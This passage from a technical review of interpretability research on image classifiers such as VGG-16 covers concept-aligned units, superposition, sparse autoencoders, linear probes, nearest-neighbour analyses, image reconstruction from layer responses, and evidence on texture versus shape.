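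Combinations of units had an unfair advantage over single units in segmentation. As in Network Dissection, one unit marks too few positions to cover a large concept, while 16 units together could cover much more. Classification doesn't have this problem, and combinations usually did better there too.

But a concept didn't need the whole layer. In conv5, which has 256 units, segmentation scores peaked with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Most kinds of concept needed about 50 units for classification.

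Fong and Vedaldi tested only the last few convolutional layers of VGG-16, so the trend across layers comes from AlexNet alone. The VGG-16 layers included conv5_3 from versions trained on ImageNet and on Places365. Combining units improved performance two- to fourfold in the networks trained with labels, including VGG-16, and five- to sixfold in AlexNets trained without labels. This suggests that the AlexNets trained without labels spread the concepts more widely.

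Fong and Vedaldi also compared VGG-16 with GoogLeNet in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*. Two GoogLeNet layers with 14 × 14 maps scored higher on segmentation than VGG-16's late layers, whose maps are the same size. GoogLeNet's final layer, with 7 × 7 maps, scored lower than VGG-16's conv5_3. Segmentation scores therefore depend on a map's resolution as well as on what the layer has learned.

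A learned combination shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, because the later layers might never combine the units using those weights. In the example above, the sum A + B affects the classification only if some later unit computes something similar.

### Random directions and the rotation test

If a concept can lie along any direction, single units may not be special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using AlexNet and a network trained on handwritten digits. They chose random weights for the units of a layer and collected the images with the highest weighted sums of activations. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activation space as a whole rather than in individual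 units.

They judged the images by eye and looked only at those with the highest sums. Images far along the same direction are likely to produce similar patterns of responses, so they may look alike whatever the direction. The result is good evidence that the layer places similar images close together, but weaker evidence that single units have no special role.

Bau and colleagues tested this more systematically with the random mixtures of AlexNet units described earlier, which matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units. They made the mixtures by rotating the activation space of conv5. In the two-unit example, a 45° rotation would replace A and B with (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. The first of these is a dog detector, so a rotation can create detectors as well as destroy them. In AlexNet, smaller rotations caused smaller drops in the number of concepts matched.

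The next layer could undo a rotation and leave every classification unchanged, so the units' match with concepts must come from how training arranged the information. If every direction were equally meaningful, the number of matches should have stayed about the same after the rotation.

Ablation experiments suggest the same. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports that the effects of removing a single unit are more concentrated on particular classes than the effects of removing a random direction, although the difference in overall accuracy was small.

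These findings are compatible with Net2Vec. Units match concepts better than random directions do, and well-chosen combinations of units usually match them better still. But the rotation test used AlexNet, so VGG-16's units may not be equally well aligned with concepts.

### Units with several meanings

Fong and Vedaldi found 13 AlexNet conv5 units that each matched several concepts with an IoU above 15%. Unit 66 matched horses, sheep and cows about equally well, and seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals. Unit 248 matched labyrinths, bicycles, steering wheels and paisley, which can all contain circles or swirls. Such a unit may respond consistently to one visual feature that is missing from the list of concepts.

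That explanation is harder to apply to the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call units that respond to unrelated things *polysemantic*. A common hypothesis for why they occur is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units.

For example, two units could represent three concepts with the responses (1, 0) for a cat, (0, 1) for a car and (1, 1) for a lamp. The first unit then responds to both cats and lamps, although they are unrelated. The next layer can still separate all three:

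cat = ReLU(u₁ − u₂)

car = ReLU(u₂ − u₁)

lamp = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1.5)

A cat alone gives 1, 0 and 0, a car gives 0, 1 and 0, and a lamp gives 0, 0 and 0.5. The scheme fails when a cat and a car appear together, because their responses add up to (1, 1), which is the code for a lamp. Sharing units therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also argues that networks need non-linear steps to limit interference between overlapping directions.

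If the superposition hypothesis is correct, researchers should look for directions in activation space rather than individual units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts a direction as a kind of "unit".

### What sparse autoencoders have found

A *sparse autoencoder* searches for such directions without a list of concepts. It approximates a layer's responses x at one image position as

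x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction and each f is the strength of that feature in the image. There are usually several times as many features as units. Training rewards an accurate approximation but penalises large values of f, so only a few features are active at once.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. Earlier researchers had failed to categorise one unit in the second of these layers. The autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and striped patterns. It also found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covered.

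One unit in a later layer responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected the third feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, as one would expect if the unit combined two separate features.

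Gorton presents these as examples rather than a systematic survey. They show that even visual primitives can be spread over several units, so counting edge or curve units may miss some of what an early layer represents.

Sharma's *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied object parts in the last stage of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network newer than VGG, after training it to identify aircraft. Several features matched recognisable aircraft structures. Sharma also blurred image patches and suppressed selected features to measure how these changes affected the network's confidence in each class. However, some features had several meanings, and their locations were imprecise.

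Sparse autoencoders don't necessarily find the most interpretable directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), their directions scored higher for interpretability than single units, but directions found by *k*-means, a simple clustering method, scored highest.

Nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder trained on VGG. The closest work is *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022), which studies VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It uses singular value decomposition to break each layer's weights into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly the layer passes a signal from one to the other. One example shows the directions that two photographs of dogs share in the 11th convolutional layer, conv5_1. The method can't find more output directions than the layer has units, and those it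 finds are all at right angles to each other, so it can't recover the larger set of overlapping directions that superposition predicts.

### A car detector built from windows and wheels

Even after finding better directions, researchers still need evidence from the weights between layers or from interventions on the earlier responses to show that the network builds later concepts from earlier ones.

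The best-known example comes from the Circuits project, which studied InceptionV1 rather than VGG. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined the weights leading into a car detector from units for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. The weights from the window unit are positive at the top of the car detector's filter and negative at the bottom, while those from the wheel unit are the reverse. The weights from the car-body unit are positive, especially towards the bottom. The detector therefore responds most to windows above wheels, as on a real car.

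This is much better evidence than a sequence of pictures, because the weights specify which parts the unit combines and where those parts must be. But it covers only one unit, and weights don't show how much each input matters on real photographs. A connection with a weight of 2 contributes only 0.2 if the earlier unit's response is 0.1, while one with a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 if the response is 4.

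InceptionV1 assembles its car representation in one unit, but the next layer spreads it over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues regarded this as superposition, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. A concept is therefore not always easiest to find in the last layer.

### Tracing relevance through VGG-16

*Relevance propagation* uses both weights and responses. It starts with the score for a class and divides it among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed. If a unit's response of 10 came from contributions of 6 and 4, for instance, the two inputs receive 60% and 40% of its relevance. Repeating this step traces the score back through the network to the pixels.

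*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) applies this to single units in ImageNet-trained VGG-16 networks. One graph starts from a conv5_3 unit and a photograph of a green anole, a lizard, and shows which earlier units contributed to that unit's role in the classification. This network had batch normalisation, which rescales responses during training. Another graph, from a VGG-16 without batch normalisation, traces a conv5_3 unit for "animal in dry grassland", which the network used to recognise a leopard.

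The method adds up the relevance that reaches each earlier unit without separating the routes it took. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *joint relevance*, the share of relevance that passes through a chosen set of units in several layers. For two units, it is the sum of the relevance along all routes that contain both.

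Joint relevance can reveal links that a search through one layer at a time would miss. Suppose that two late units, P and Q, carry 60% and 40% of the relevance for a class. P receives 10% from each of six earlier units, while Q receives 35% from one earlier unit. Someone who starts with P, the more relevant unit, will find only 10% links and miss the 35% link to Q. In VGG-16, Xiong and colleagues used joint relevance to identify groups of channels in different layers that together focused on characteristic features of a class.

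These methods describe how VGG-16 reached its output, so they are more informative than lists of units by layer. But they depend on a rule for dividing relevance among units and on the names people give those units. A strong link from a unit called "spots" to one called "leopard" is evidence that the network builds concepts from simpler ones only if both names are accurate.

### Wheels and asphalt in block 4

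Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, mapped links between concepts in all 13 convolutional layers of an ImageNet-trained VGG-16. Each concept was a cluster of similar responses, so it could involve many units.

For each class, they took 50 photographs and divided them into regions with similar responses, starting at the last layer and subdividing the regions at each earlier one. They passed each region through the network on its own and grouped regions with similar responses into concepts. To measure the link between an earlier concept and a later one, they found the direction that separated the earlier concept from random images. They calculated whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's response closer to the centre of the later concept. The link's strength was the share of the later concept's regions for which this was true.

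In the map for "tow truck", wheels and asphalt in conv4_1 feed into "wheel on the road" in conv4_2. In the map for "church", a roof and the sky combine into a roof with sky behind it. At the start of the network, oriented patterns and the colour brown contribute to oriented patterns in green and brown. These are the most direct examples of composition in VGG-16, although the middle-layer examples combine an object part with its background rather than combining several parts into an object.

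Some of the nesting comes from the method, because Kowal and colleagues looked for earlier-layer concepts inside the regions of later-layer ones. A wheel therefore had to lie within a larger region such as "wheel on the road". They measured the strength of the link separately, so it could still have been weak. Repeated subdivision also tends to produce more concepts in earlier layers. The average number peaked at about 20 per class, 30–40% of the way through the network, and fell to about two in the last convolutional layer, usually the object and its background.

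Kowal and colleagues also tested how suppressing concepts affects classification. Across 50 classes, accuracy fell faster when they suppressed a randomly chosen concept at each of four layers than when they suppressed a random direction. This shows that the concepts matter to the classification. However, they measured the final output rather than the later concepts, so the test doesn't show whether suppressing wheels weakens "wheel on the road".

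### ConceptFlow and the removal of links

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) intervened on the connections themselves, but in much smaller networks than VGG. A three-layer network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and a five-layer one classified ten kinds of animal as carnivores or herbivores. Both included a module that scored a fixed list of concepts, such as strokes and corners for digits, or colours and body parts for animals.

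The researchers found the concepts associated with a filter by blending a picture of what the filter had learned into each input image and recording the module's scores. They linked two concepts in neighbouring layers when their scores rose and fell together across images, as measured by rank correlation. One path for the digit 7 led from vertical strokes and curves to cornered shapes and then to the digit.

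A correlation can't show which concept produces the other. Mu and colleagues based the direction on their own ordering of the concepts from simple to complex. Most links between filters contained flows in both directions, which doesn't fit a simple progression from strokes to digits. The scores also come from a module at the end of the network, so a filter in the first layer can receive a high score for "digit 7" without detecting sevens itself.

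The researchers then set the weights of linked connections to zero. In the digit network, removing nearly 30% of the connections this way reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they removed unlinked connections instead, accuracy was still around 60% after almost 95% of them were gone. In the animal network, removing linked connections eventually reduced accuracy to about 40%, compared with about 60% for the other methods, but it didn't always reduce accuracy fastest.

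The digit result is good evidence that the linked connections matter for classification. But they could matter for reasons unrelated to their labels, such as carrying stronger signals. Mu and colleagues measured only whether the network still gave the right answer. A direct test of composition would be to remove the connections from corner filters to a filter for sevens and check whether that filter stopped responding to sevens but still responded to other features.

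## Semantic information that can be read from a whole layer

Researchers can also study all of a layer's responses at once, without searching for detectors or small groups of units. They can measure how well a simple classifier predicts categories from the responses, compare the images that produce similar responses, or try to rebuild an image using only the layer's responses to it.

### How linear probes work

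A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a layer's responses, such as the one Simonyan and Zisserman trained on fc7. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) sets out the method for any layer.

1. Freeze the trained network so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run labelled images through it and record one layer's responses, h.
3. Train a classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the labels from h. W contains a weight for every combination of response and class, and b a constant for every class.
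4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new images, then repeat with the other layers.

Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many points without affecting the network. Training a probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. A low score therefore reflects the layer's responses rather than an unlucky training run.

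The main practical difficulty is the size of the probe. VGG-16's conv1_1 produces 3.2 million responses per image, so a probe for 1,000 classes would need 3.2 billion weights, about 23 times as many as VGG-16 itself. A probe that large could memorise its training images. Alain and Bengio suggest keeping a fixed random sample of the responses, or averaging each feature map to one number. Averaging discards the positions of the responses. It would also leave 64 numbers for conv1_1 but 512 for conv5_3, which gives the later layer an advantage.

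### Probe accuracy at different depths

Alain and Bengio used averaging on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 224 × 224 images. They placed probes at the 16 junctions where a shortcut rejoins the main path. The table shows some of the results.

| Junction | Channels | Probe error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 3 | 99 |
| 1 | 256 | 94 |
| 3 | 256 | 88 |
| 4 | 512 | 87 |
| 7 | 512 | 76 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 77 |
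| 13 | 1,024 | 51 |
| 14 | 2,048 | 41 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 31 |

The error fell at every junction except the eighth. Extra channels can't explain most of the drop. The error hardly changed at junctions 4 and 8, where the number of channels doubled, but it fell by 26 points between junctions 8 and 13, where the number stayed the same. Probes on Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, showed the same steady improvement. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising, because training directly rewards linear separation only in the last layer.

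They left VGG-16 and VGG-19 for future work, and layer-by-layer ImageNet accuracies for those two networks are hard to find. The nearest substitute comes from *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which used VGGm-17, a VGG network with averaging in place of the two fully connected layers before the output. In a version trained on 100 ImageNet classes at 32 × 32 pixels, probes for those classes reached 95% of the final accuracy only at layer 14. If VGGm-17 has the same 16 convolutional layers as VGG-19, which seems likely from its name, layer 14 is conv5_2.

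The classes therefore kept getting easier to read until late in the network, although probe accuracy on other image datasets peaked earlier. Harun and colleagues divided each curve by its highest value, so their figures show where accuracy rises but can't be compared with the ResNet-50 errors.

Later work found that accuracy doesn't rise steadily in every kind of network. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) studied a vision transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to each other instead of sliding filters across it. Its early layers became more linearly separable during training, then less so. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) used probes to classify textures and found that accuracy peaked in the middle of iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel of an image. In the other models, accuracy peaked in the last layer.

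Averages over many classes can also hide sudden changes. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, trained a separate probe for each ImageNet class. In ConvNeXt, the probe for one class reached 100% accuracy early on, fell to 50%, and jumped up and down from layer to layer. They used ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs per class, and kept 10% for testing. Each test may have included only about five photographs of the class, so some of the jumps could be noise. But the curves for iGPT and the vision transformer were much smoother in the same test.

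Any probe result also needs a baseline, because even random filters can make classes easier to separate. In a small untrained network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers. For ImageNet, *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) lists an accuracy of 12.9% for a convolutional network with random weights and 17.4% for a linear classifier on hand-designed features. The ResNet-50 probes didn't clearly beat the random network's error of about 87% until the fifth junction. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ, but it suggests that the early layers had done little to make object classes linearly readable.

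### Information that is present, readable or used

A successful probe shows that a category is linearly readable from a layer, which is a stronger claim than that the layer contains the information. It does not show that the network uses that information.

A later layer can't contain more information about the category than an earlier one. If Y depends only on X, and Z only on Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

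where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. In VGG, every layer depends only on the one before, so conv5_3 can't reveal more about whether a photograph shows a dog than the pixels do. What can improve is the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image printed as rows of computer code. The code contains all the information, but a person who saw only the code wouldn't recognise the lion in time to escape.

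A small example shows how a layer can make a category readable while losing information. Suppose an image has a left half, l, and a right half, r, each either dark (0) or bright (1). The image belongs to the category "edge" if its halves differ. A layer has two units, u = ReLU(l − r) and v = ReLU(r − l).

| l | r | Edge? | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
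| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No linear classifier can separate the categories using the pixels alone. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold b, classifying the two edge images correctly requires w₁ > b and w₂ > b, so w₁ + w₂ > 2b. The dark image requires b > 0, which makes w₁ + w₂ > b, but the bright image requires w₁ + w₂ < b. The best linear classifier therefore gets three of the four images right. After the layer, a threshold of 0.5 on u + v gets all four right.

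If the four images are equally common, the pixels contain 2 bits of information and the layer's responses contain only 1.5, because the layer responds identically to the all-dark and all-bright images. Both contain 1 bit of information about the category, so the layer adds none. A probe's accuracy would still rise from 75% on the pixels to 100% on the layer's responses.

For the same reason, low probe accuracy in an early VGG layer doesn't mean that the layer is useless for recognising objects. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 one layer at a time. In some, each new layer was trained to make the classes as linearly separable as possible, while in others it was trained to provide a good input for a small network with further layers. Linear separability rose faster at first in the networks trained directly for it, but levelled off at a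 lower value. So an early layer can prepare information for later layers in ways that a linear probe doesn't detect.

High probe accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information, for the same reason as with Net2Vec's learned combinations. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) uses probes to test whether sensitive attributes of people can be read from intermediate layers of ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet training doesn't reward recognising such attributes, so even if a probe can read them, they could be a by-product of other features and have no effect on the classification. An ablation experiment could test this.

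Nor does a probe reveal what visual evidence it relies on. It might recognise dogs by their outline or by their fur.

### What neighbouring images have in common

Another approach is to find each image's *nearest neighbours*, the images that produce the most similar responses in the layer. If a layer represents categories, the neighbours of a Samoyed on a lawn should be other Samoyeds, whatever the background. This comparison needs no trained classifier. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* reports that a measure based on neighbours captured relationships between sets of texture images that linear probes missed.

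Mahaut and Baroni examined neighbours in four models newer than VGG. ConvNeXt and ViT, a vision transformer, were trained to classify images, while DINOv2 and iGPT were trained without category labels. For a photograph of a dog, the neighbours in early layers mostly had similar green backgrounds. In the middle layers, they were four-legged mammals, often in the same position as the dog. In the last layers of every model except iGPT, they were dogs, often of the same breed but not always in the same pose.

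To measure this, Mahaut and Baroni scored photographs for three simple properties: the share of pixels on an edge, the warmth of the colours and the roughness of the texture. For each property, they formed three groups of 100 photographs, one each for the highest, middle and lowest scores. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it, compared with 15.2% for random neighbours. Colour had an especially strong influence.

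This share fell in the later layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. Mahaut and Baroni also used photographs that several people had named and checked whether neighbours had the same names. Agreement increased with depth in every model except iGPT, where it was low throughout and highest in the middle.

VGG was trained to classify, as were ConvNeXt and ViT, so they are better guides than iGPT or DINOv2 to what images with similar activations in a VGG layer would have in common. The results for iGPT suggest that depth alone doesn't produce a final layer organised by category. Predicting pixels requires information about colour and texture, so a network trained to do it is likely to represent them again in its last layers. DINOv2 shows that a layer can be organised by both category and visual features, so semantic information can increase without a loss of visual detail.

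### When broad and fine categories separate in VGG-19

In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis completed in 2022, Doimo (2025) tracked each image's neighbours through the layers of an ImageNet-trained VGG-19 with batch normalisation. The analysis used 300 photographs from each of 300 classes, all from ImageNet's training set. The late layers might look less orderly on photographs the network had not been trained on.

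On average, 80% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours at the output belonged to the image's class, compared with about 0.3% by chance. Most of the increase came abruptly near the end of the network.

Doimo also looked for larger groups of images. The method estimates how crowded the activation space is around each image from the distance to its nearest neighbours. Two crowded regions count as separate groups if a sufficiently sparse region lies between them. The method uses category labels only to describe the groups after finding them.

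In VGG-19, the images formed a single group until the last few convolutional layers. By layer 15, they formed two large groups of 29,480 and 42,225 images. If the layer numbers in the thesis include only convolutional layers, layer 15 is conv5_3. Animals made up 70% of the first group and objects 57% of the second. Max-pooling then moved the two groups so close together that they registered as one under the method, although their members had not mixed. In the three fully connected layers, the large groups gradually split into smaller ones that matched individual classes better.

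This supports the view that broad categories form before fine ones, but the broad division is weak in VGG-19. Objects make up about 55% of ImageNet, so a group with 57% objects hardly differs from the whole collection. The evidence is clearer in ResNet-152, where Doimo found groups for animals and objects at layer 97 and groups for individual classes only after layer 142.

The fine division was also incomplete. VGG-19's output had 280 groups, close to the number of classes, but about 57,000 of the 90,000 images were mostly in large groups that mixed several classes. This is compatible with the 80% figure for nearest neighbours, because a photograph of a terrier can have mostly terriers around it even if no gap separates the terriers from the spaniels.

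Probing and grouping can give very different results for the same layer. In Doimo's tests on ResNet-152, probe accuracy rose almost linearly with depth, but groups that matched the categories appeared only in the later layers. A probe can use labels to draw a boundary through a continuous cloud of images, while the grouping method needs a gap between groups. Doimo didn't make this comparison for VGG-19, where readable information could still increase gradually before conv5_3 even though the groups appear late.

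Grouped by their raw pixels, the images formed two main groups, roughly light and dark photographs. ResNet-152 had removed this division by layer 34. In that layer, a few very plain images, such as blobs on uniform backgrounds, became neighbours of almost every other image, and one was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 images. Comparing neighbours in such a layer therefore reveals little about what most images have in common. The number of groups also depends on how the method measures crowding. Another setting split the raw pixels into 49 groups, most of them very small.

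### Rebuilding an image from one layer

In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) investigated what a layer retains by trying to reconstruct the image from its responses. If Φ(x₀) is the list of a layer's responses to a photograph x₀, the method, like activation maximisation, starts from random noise and searches for an image x, but one that minimises

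C × ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² ÷ ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x).

The fraction measures how far the layer's responses to x are from its responses to the photograph. R(x) penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and C sets the balance between the fraction and this penalty. The search uses only the layer's responses to the photograph. If several images match these responses equally well, the layer has lost whatever distinguishes them. In the example with two halves, the search could return an all-dark image or an all-bright one, because both produce the same responses.

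Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the method to AlexNet, VGG-M (an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet), and the VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The middle column of the table gives the number of responses that VGG-16 produces for a 224 × 224 image, which consists of 150,528 numbers.

| VGG-16 layer | Responses | What the reconstruction preserved |
|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 3,211,264 | nearly everything |
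| conv4_3 | 401,408 | details of the particular photograph, less sharply |
| conv5_3 | 100,352 | details of the particular photograph, more fuzzily |
| fc6 and fc7 | 4,096 each | similar parts in a different arrangement |
| fc8 | 1,000 | a few details of the particular photograph |

Every layer before the fourth pooling step produces more numbers than the image contains, so accurate reconstructions from the early layers are unsurprising. Block 5, taken as a whole, still preserves details such as the eyes and nose of a fox, which is more surprising. VGG-16 preserved these details more accurately than VGG-M did, despite having many more layers.

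Comparing reconstructions from different random starts shows what information a layer has lost. Four conv5_2 reconstructions of a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird, showed the legs in slightly different positions. Those from fc7 contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different places and sizes. In an fc7 reconstruction of a monkey, an eye was about 20% larger than in the original. The convolutional layers therefore seem to tolerate small changes in pose, while the fully connected layers seem to tolerate much larger changes in arrangement.

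This is some evidence of invariance, but not entirely the kind a semantic representation needs. Such a representation should recognize a bird in a new pose but distinguish it from a jumble of bird parts, and fc7 produced almost the same responses to the jumble as to the original photograph.

Some of the blur in reconstructions from deeper layers may come from the method. Mahendran and Vedaldi set C to 300 up to conv4_3, then reduced it to 100 and 20 in block 5 and to 1 from fc6 onwards, so the penalty for rough images had much more influence in the later layers. They chose these settings after tests on AlexNet, in which people found smoother reconstructions from deep layers easier to interpret. With suitable settings, AlexNet usually assigned over 80% of the reconstructions the same class as the original photograph. They didn't report these measurements for VGG-16, so the evidence for that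 network is limited to a few example images.

### What the fully connected layers add

Each fc6 unit has a separate weight for every position in block 5's maps, so it can combine evidence from opposite corners of the image. It could respond only when there is an eye near the top and a foot near the bottom, or respond equally to an eye anywhere. The reconstructions suggest that fc6 and fc7 have lost much, but not all, of the original spatial arrangement.

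Both fc6 and fc7 apply ReLU after their weighted sums, so they can make categories linearly readable that were not readable before. The last layer can't do this. If h is the list of fc7's responses, fc8 computes Wh + b, and a probe with weights v on those scores computes

v·(Wh + b) = (vW)·h + v·b.

A linear probe on fc8's scores computes a weighted sum of fc7's responses plus a constant, so any category it can read from fc8 can already be read from fc7. In effect, fc8 is itself a linear probe on fc7, trained for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It can still change which images are neighbours, because its weight matrix stretches some directions in the activation space and shrinks others. The groups of images in VGG-19's output could therefore be easier to separate than those in fc7, even if no category had become easier for a linear probe to read.

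It is harder to say how much fc6 and fc7 add to what a probe can read from block 5, because the best layer-by-layer comparison is for another network. Zeiler and Fergus trained linear classifiers on different layers of their modified AlexNet, pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on two other photo datasets. In their network, layer 5 is the last convolutional layer and layer 7 corresponds to fc7.

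| Layer | Caltech-101 accuracy (%) | Caltech-256 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 66.2 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 5 | 86.2 | 65.6 |
| 7 | 85.5 | 71.7 |

The fully connected layers made almost no difference on Caltech-101 but added 6 points on Caltech-256, which has more classes. With a softmax classifier instead, the gains were 2.5 and 6.9 points, respectively. This is consistent with the VGG-19 results, where the fully connected layers mainly separate classes that are still mixed after block 5. But it also means that much of the category information was already linearly readable in the last convolutional layer.

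A VGG-style network can also classify images without fc6 and fc7. VGGm-17 averages its last feature maps and passes the averages straight to the output layer, which can only compute weighted sums of them. The convolutional layers alone therefore have to make the classes linearly readable.

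## Whole shapes or local textures in the deep layers

On the usual account, VGG's late layers combine parts into the shapes of objects. If so, a probe that detects dogs from these layers' activations should depend on the dogs' outline rather than their fur. On a rival account, the late layers detect small patches of texture that tend to occur with a class, without combining them into anything larger.

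In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues call these accounts the *shape hypothesis* and the *texture hypothesis*. They define an object's shape as all the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. Texture has the same definition as before, so bottles count as a texture only when many of them fill the picture.

Researchers can't use ordinary photographs to tell whether the deep layers respond to whole shapes or local textures, because a photograph that shows elephant skin nearly always shows the shape of an elephant too. They have to remove one of the cues or make the two conflict.

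### A texture model built from VGG-19

Some of the earliest evidence for the texture hypothesis came from a project with a different aim. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to generate new samples of a texture from a single example, and used the ImageNet-trained VGG-19 to describe the original. Such a description has to ignore position, because two photographs of the same gravel have their stones in different places. They therefore reduced each layer to a *Gram matrix*, a table that records how strongly each pair of units responds at the same positions. If Fᵢₖ is the response of unit i at position k, the entry for units i and j is

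Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ.

Suppose a unit for stripes has responses 3, 0, 1, 0 at a layer's four positions, and a unit for brown has responses 2, 0, 1, 0. Their entry in the matrix is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If both patterns move together, to 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 2, the entry is still 7, so the matrix doesn't show where the brown stripes are. If only the brown moves, to 0, 2, 0, 1, the entry falls to 0 because no position has both stripes and brown.

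To generate a texture, the method starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the new image's Gram matrices, Ĝ, match those of the original. For a layer with N units and M positions, the mismatch is

E = Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Ĝᵢⱼ)² ÷ (4N²M²),

and the search minimises a weighted sum of E over the chosen layers.

Textures generated from conv1_1 alone looked much like noise. As more layers were added, the textures matched the structure of the original at larger and larger scales. With every layer up to pool4, they were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and adding later layers brought no further improvement. Some very regular patterns, such as brick walls, still came out wrong. The method failed completely in a VGG network with random weights, so the features it needs must come from training. A trained network similar to AlexNet produced worse textures than VGG-19.

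When Gatys and colleagues gave the method a photograph of an object instead of a texture, it kept small regions intact but scrambled their arrangement. The intact regions grew as the researchers added layers, which they attribute to the growth of the receptive fields.

### Recognising objects without positions

These textures show that VGG-19 encodes surface patterns in great detail, but not that it uses them to recognise objects. Gatys and colleagues therefore computed the Gram matrices of all the ImageNet training images and trained a linear classifier on each layer's matrices. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones, rose from layer to layer and reached 87.7% at pool5, compared with 88.6% for the full VGG-19 on the same central crops.

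Geirhos and colleagues cite this result as a sign that local textures may be enough to solve ImageNet, but the features in pool5 are not local. VGG-19's pool5 receptive field is 268 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel image, and even a corner position's field covers 150 × 150 pixels of the image. The Gram matrix discards the arrangement of pool5's 49 positions, but each response could already depend on the arrangement of eyes, ears and muzzle within its own field. A unit that responded only to complete, correctly shaped dog faces would contribute to the matrix wherever the face was.

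The smaller effective receptive fields weaken this objection for an object that fills the picture, but they can still cover a head or a small animal.

The Gram matrix also keeps some information about position. Gatys and colleagues noticed that some feature maps, from conv3_1 onwards, respond strongly only along the borders of the image, possibly because VGG pads its maps with zeros. The product of a grass unit and a border unit would then indicate whether there was grass near the edge.

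The 87.7% figure also does not measure what a linear probe could read from pool5. Each entry in the matrix sums products of two responses, so the classifier can use combinations of features that a linear probe on the responses could not. With 512 units, the matrix has 512 × 513 ÷ 2 = 131,328 different entries, about five times as many as pool5 has responses.

Gatys and colleagues drew a more modest conclusion than the texture hypothesis. An object's category doesn't depend on its position in the photograph, so a network trained to name categories should let a classifier ignore position. Their result supports this and suggests that the coarse 7 × 7 arrangement adds little to what pool5's units encode. It leaves open whether those units respond to shapes.

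### Classification from 33-pixel patches

Limiting the receptive field gives a cleaner test. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 to create BagNet, which classifies an image from small patches without using their spatial arrangement. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, close to the receptive field of VGG-16's conv3_2, its top-5 accuracy was 87.6%. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, it performed about as well as AlexNet.

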